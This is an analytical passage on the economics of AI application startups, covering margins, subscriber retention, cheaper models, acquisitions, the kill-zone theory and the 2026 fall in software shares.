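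Executives may be too optimistic about their own companies, and ICONIQ invests in companies like theirs. But the margin forecast for 2026 was 52% in December 2025 and had hardly changed by the middle of 2026, when executives had several months of real costs to base it on. SaaStr (2026) reports that ICONIQ expects the average margin of AI applications to reach 60% in 2027. PitchBook (2026) advised lenders to be wary of software companies with margins below 60%, so the average AI application would only just meet that threshold.

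A subscriber's value also depends on how many payments she makes before she cancels. If a company loses 10% of its subscribers each month, the average subscriber makes ten payments. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar compared about 3,500 software companies, using data up to September 2025. He measured *gross revenue retention*, the share of subscription revenue that a company keeps from the same customers after a year, ignoring upgrades. AI products that cost less than $50 a month kept 23%. Ordinary software at those prices kept about 20 percentage points more.

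Keeping 23% of subscribers over a year means losing about 11.5% a month, so the average subscriber makes 8.7 payments. Keeping 43% means losing about 6.8% a month, which gives 14.7 payments. The results below are for a $20 monthly subscription, rounded to the nearest $10.

| Product | Gross margin | Average payments | Gross profit per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 76% | 14.7 | $220 |
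| AI application | 45% | 8.7 | $80 |
| AI application with ordinary software's margin | 76% | 8.7 | $130 |
| AI application with ordinary software's retention | 45% | 14.7 | $130 |
| AI application with the margin projected for 2027 | 59% | 8.7 | $100 |

The low margin and the early cancellations reduce the AI subscriber's value by about the same amount. Even if the margin improves as much as ICONIQ expects, that subscriber will be worth less than half as much as the ordinary one.

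The $80 has to cover the cost of finding the subscriber, as well as engineers and rent. Ambassador (2026), which sells customer-referral software, reports that in a survey of 342 business software companies, the median company took 16 months to recover the cost of winning a customer. A $20 AI application has to recover that cost sooner, because its average subscriber leaves after nine months. It needs existing users to bring in new ones, as happened with Otter's bot.

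A free rival hurts a startup mainly by lowering the price it can charge. In the note-taking example, $11 of each $20 payment goes to inference and other direct costs. If a built-in version forces the startup to charge $14, it keeps $3 per payment instead of $9, so a subscriber who stays just as long is worth two-thirds less to the company.

### How long customers stay

Poyar's results depend heavily on price. AI products that cost $50 to $249 a month kept 45% of their revenue over a year, 15 percentage points less than ordinary business software. Those above $250 kept 70%, about the same as ordinary business software. At 70%, the average customer makes 34 monthly payments, well over the 16 needed to recover the sales cost.

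Poyar's explanation is that expensive products are more embedded in a company's work and connect to more of its other software. That fits the difference between the ten-dollar PDF website and the litigators' summary tool. But expensive products also tend to come with annual contracts, which he found keep more revenue than monthly ones. His sample included only about 200 AI companies, so each price group is small. The median AI company's revenue retention also rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% by September, probably because many people who were only trying the products had left.

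RevenueCat, whose software manages subscriptions for phone apps, covers more than 115,000 apps in its *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026). Apps that depend on AI for their main function earned a median of $30.16 per paying user in the first year, 41% more than the $21.37 for other apps, according to PPC Land. They also lost subscribers about 30% faster. Annual subscriber retention was 21.1% for AI apps and 30.7% for the rest, according to E-Commerce Times' *AI Apps Generate Revenue but Struggle With Retention*.

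Higher revenue per user doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. If the AI apps had a 45% margin and the other apps 76%, the AI apps would make $13.57 per paying user in the first year and the other apps $16.24. Phone apps also pay fees to Apple and Google, so their actual margins may differ.

Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), who work for Andreessen Horowitz, think these comparisons are unfair to AI companies. Many people pay for an AI product for a month out of curiosity, so in *Retention Is All You Need* Rodriguez and Immerman measure retention from the third month, when most of the curious have gone. If 100 people subscribe, with 40 left after three months and 36 after twelve, the usual measure gives 36% retention and theirs gives 90%.

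Rodriguez and Immerman's measure is better for judging whether the product is useful to the people who need it, but worse for judging whether the business makes money, because the company paid to attract all 100 subscribers. If each cost $50 in advertising, the company spent $125 for each of the 40 left in the third month. They recommend tracking this cost per remaining subscriber too. Their benchmarks come from dozens of top-performing companies, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

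Companies that sell to businesses do better. SuccessCoaching's *IV. The Proof* (2026) reports gross revenue retention of 87% for companies that are built around AI or have added it, compared with 85% for their peers. The AI group has only 36 companies, and combining the two kinds could hide a weakness in the startups. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that median retention for ordinary business software fell by four points in 2025, and by the same amount among the stronger companies.

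None of these figures separates customers who left for a built-in version from those who lost interest. PPC Land reports that people who cancel phone apps mostly say the app cost too much or they didn't use it enough. Someone who switched to the summary button in Google Docs could truthfully give either reason. A survey asking former customers what they now use for the same task would be more informative.

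### Why cheaper models don't settle it

Falling model prices are the main reason to expect better margins. SaaStr attributes the improvement in ICONIQ's figures to cheaper inference, larger scale and sending easy requests to cheaper models. It does not think companies have become able to charge more.

Suppose cheaper models cut the direct cost of serving the $20 subscriber from $11 to $5.50. The startup's profit on each payment rises from $9 to $14.50. But an imitator that sells a similar tool for $12 sees its profit rise from $1 to $6.50, and can now afford to advertise. If the startup has to match the $12 price, its profit also becomes $6.50, less than the $9 it made before. The office suite's owner, whose costs fall too, can add the feature to its cheapest plan. So a startup gains from cheaper models only if something else lets it hold its price.

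Model makers also struggle to keep customers, which probably helps push prices down. Tunguz (2026) estimates that at most about 40% of a model's customers remain in the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for software companies. This competition among suppliers benefits both a startup that pays to use their models and the startup's imitators.

Cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper. One company in ICONIQ's survey budgeted ten cents for each run of an AI agent but paid more than $1.50 because the agent kept retrying and correcting itself. A startup that charges a flat monthly price has to absorb that increase.

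AI has also made imitators cheaper to create. Developers launched about 2,000 subscription apps in January 2022 and more than 14,700 in January 2026, according to RevenueCat. Apps launched in 2025 or later earned only 3% of subscription revenue, a small share to divide among so many apps, while those from before 2020 earned 69%. Some of that gap exists because new apps have had less time to find customers.

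Reaching ordinary software margins wouldn't guarantee a profit. The 69 companies in Tunguz's sample kept 76 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, but they had almost no net income because they spent nearly all of that competing for customers and adding features.

### Sale, a hired team or closure

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer gets the startup's product, customers, staff and debts, and has little reason to pay much more than it would cost to do without the startup. A platform owner can now rent a model and match a feature quickly, so it won't pay much for the feature, but it may pay for things that are harder to copy. For example, SpaceX got Cursor's customers and the records of their work, and Grammarly bought products where people write.

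A buyer can also hire a startup's team and license its technology without buying the company. The licence fee goes to the company, which can pass it on to shareholders. The employees who remain may lose their leaders, as happened at Windsurf when Google hired its chief executive.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a sale was a success. CoRe Blog's *Venture capital and antitrust* notes that a buyer may close a product but keep using its technology, or may have wanted only the staff. Some startups seem to sell under pressure from a company that could copy them.

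Closures and team hires are hard to count because a company can lose its staff and still exist on paper, and many founders stop work without announcing it. The best available substitute for a count of closures comes from Kim, Kang and Song (2026), *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, which covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and users vote on them.

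Product launches rose by 40% from 2022 to 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 they had nearly doubled from their earlier level. Kim and colleagues compared launches by solo founders and by teams before and after ChatGPT, and found that by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The share of solo founders rose most in fields where teams had been the norm, such as business software and financial technology.

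Kim and colleagues classed most of these products as "one-shot" because their founders posted no update within twelve months. Among solo founders, the share of one-shot products rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT to 97% afterwards, more than twice the increase among teams.

That is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The measure counts only updates that founders post on Product Hunt, so a founder who improves an app every week but never posts there again counts as one-shot. The rate was already about 95% before ChatGPT. Because launches grew so much, the number of solo products with updates may have risen even though their share fell. For example, if solo launches doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with updates would rise from 49 to 60.

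Teams made 50% of each day's ten most popular products before ChatGPT and 53% afterwards, and the gains went mainly to teams of more than three. Kim and colleagues think founders with different experience make better products together. But popularity here means launch-day votes, not revenue, and larger teams may also have more friends to ask for votes.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites studies that found 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting one. It adds that a working prototype still lacks proven demand, reliability, approvals and a way to reach customers. AI has made prototypes cheap to build, but a feature usually lacks those other things.

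### The kill zone

Acquisitions by large companies may also affect startups that nobody buys. Some venture investors say that the biggest platforms are surrounded by a "kill zone", a set of markets where new startups can't raise money. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) presents an economic model in which the prospect of a sale to Google can deter investors, though one might expect it to attract them.

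In the model, a startup launches a better platform than the incumbent's. The price the incumbent will pay for the startup depends on how many customers the startup could win by staying independent, which depends on how many app makers adapt their products to the new platform. If app makers expect the incumbent to buy the startup soon, they don't adapt. The startup then wins fewer customers, so the incumbent can buy it for less and investors have less reason to fund it. A later version of *Kill Zone* applies the same reasoning to customers, who face switching costs and may prefer to wait for the incumbent to add the new technology.

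Suppose a startup needs $30 million to launch. If customers expect it to stay independent, enough switch to make it worth $50 million, and an investor will fund it. If they expect it to sell quickly to the incumbent, few switch and the startup is worth only $15 million on its own. The incumbent then doesn't need to offer much more than $15 million, so nobody funds the startup.

Kamepalli and colleagues also looked at nine startups that Google or Facebook bought. Venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% on average over the next three years, Chicago Booth reports. After purchases by other companies, it grew by more than 40%. This makes it less likely that investment falls after any big purchase. But nine purchases is a small sample, and Google and Facebook may tend to buy when a market is already near its peak.

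Critics of the kill zone theory point to the amount of venture money available. CCIA, a technology trade association, notes that annual US venture investment rose from $29 billion in 2006 to $80 billion in 2017 and kept growing. Network Law Review argues that competition among investors lets founders hold out for longer-term funding, which makes it harder for large companies to buy them early. Neither argument disproves a kill zone, because total investment can grow while money moves away from the markets closest to Google and Facebook.

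Research on individual startups has found that those entering the tech giants' markets became less likely to raise more money and survive. But the effect was temporary, and it was concentrated among startups without patents in markets with strong network effects. The research also found no sign that the giants' acquisitions discouraged new startups from entering.

The kill zone model fits AI features poorly. It depends on customers or app makers hesitating to commit to a new platform, but people can try a PDF summarizer in a minute. A simpler deterrent is that the platform owner can copy the feature without buying the startup. PitchBook's note from early 2026 advised venture investors to avoid thin wrappers and listed ten advantages of incumbents, starting with distribution. Investors have not always followed such advice, and they kept funding Granola after Zoom's meeting summaries became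 free.

### The fall in software shares

In early 2026, stock market investors began to worry that established software companies could be absorbed too. On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Cowork, its assistant for office work. One of them reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, lost almost 16% of its market value, and LegalZoom lost nearly 20%. The selling began with legal and data companies and then spread, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026).

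Despite its headline, Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) puts the loss at about $830 billion over six trading days, or nearly 13% of the value of the S&P 500 software and services index. Anthropic's plug-ins can't explain all of it, because the six days began before their release and the index was already about 15% below its October peak. Investors feared that model makers would sell directly to the software companies' customers, and that companies would use AI to write their own software instead of buying it.

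Investors also worried that weak software companies would have trouble repaying their loans, so shares in investment firms that lend to them, such as Blackstone and KKR, fell between 3% and 11% in a day.

The index kept falling until April, losing more than 26% from late January. By 6 October it had recovered and was up 5% for the year (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6% in about six months. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the episode a misguided panic.

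By late November the index was slightly down for the year, but individual companies had fared very differently. In the Arabic-language Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, هيربرت (2026) reports that the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72% and 89%, while Salesforce and Adobe had fallen by more than 30% and Intuit by 58%. Investors no longer expect AI to replace software in general, but they still expect it to hurt some companies badly.

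Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which changed twice in ten months. The rise in earnings forecasts is better evidence that the damage had not yet happened. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centers might make AI coding a bigger threat.

Software companies' share prices matter to startups built for sale, because these companies are among the most likely buyers and often pay in shares. A buyer whose shares have fallen 30% must issue 43% more shares to pay the same price, while one whose shares have risen 72% can issue 42% fewer.
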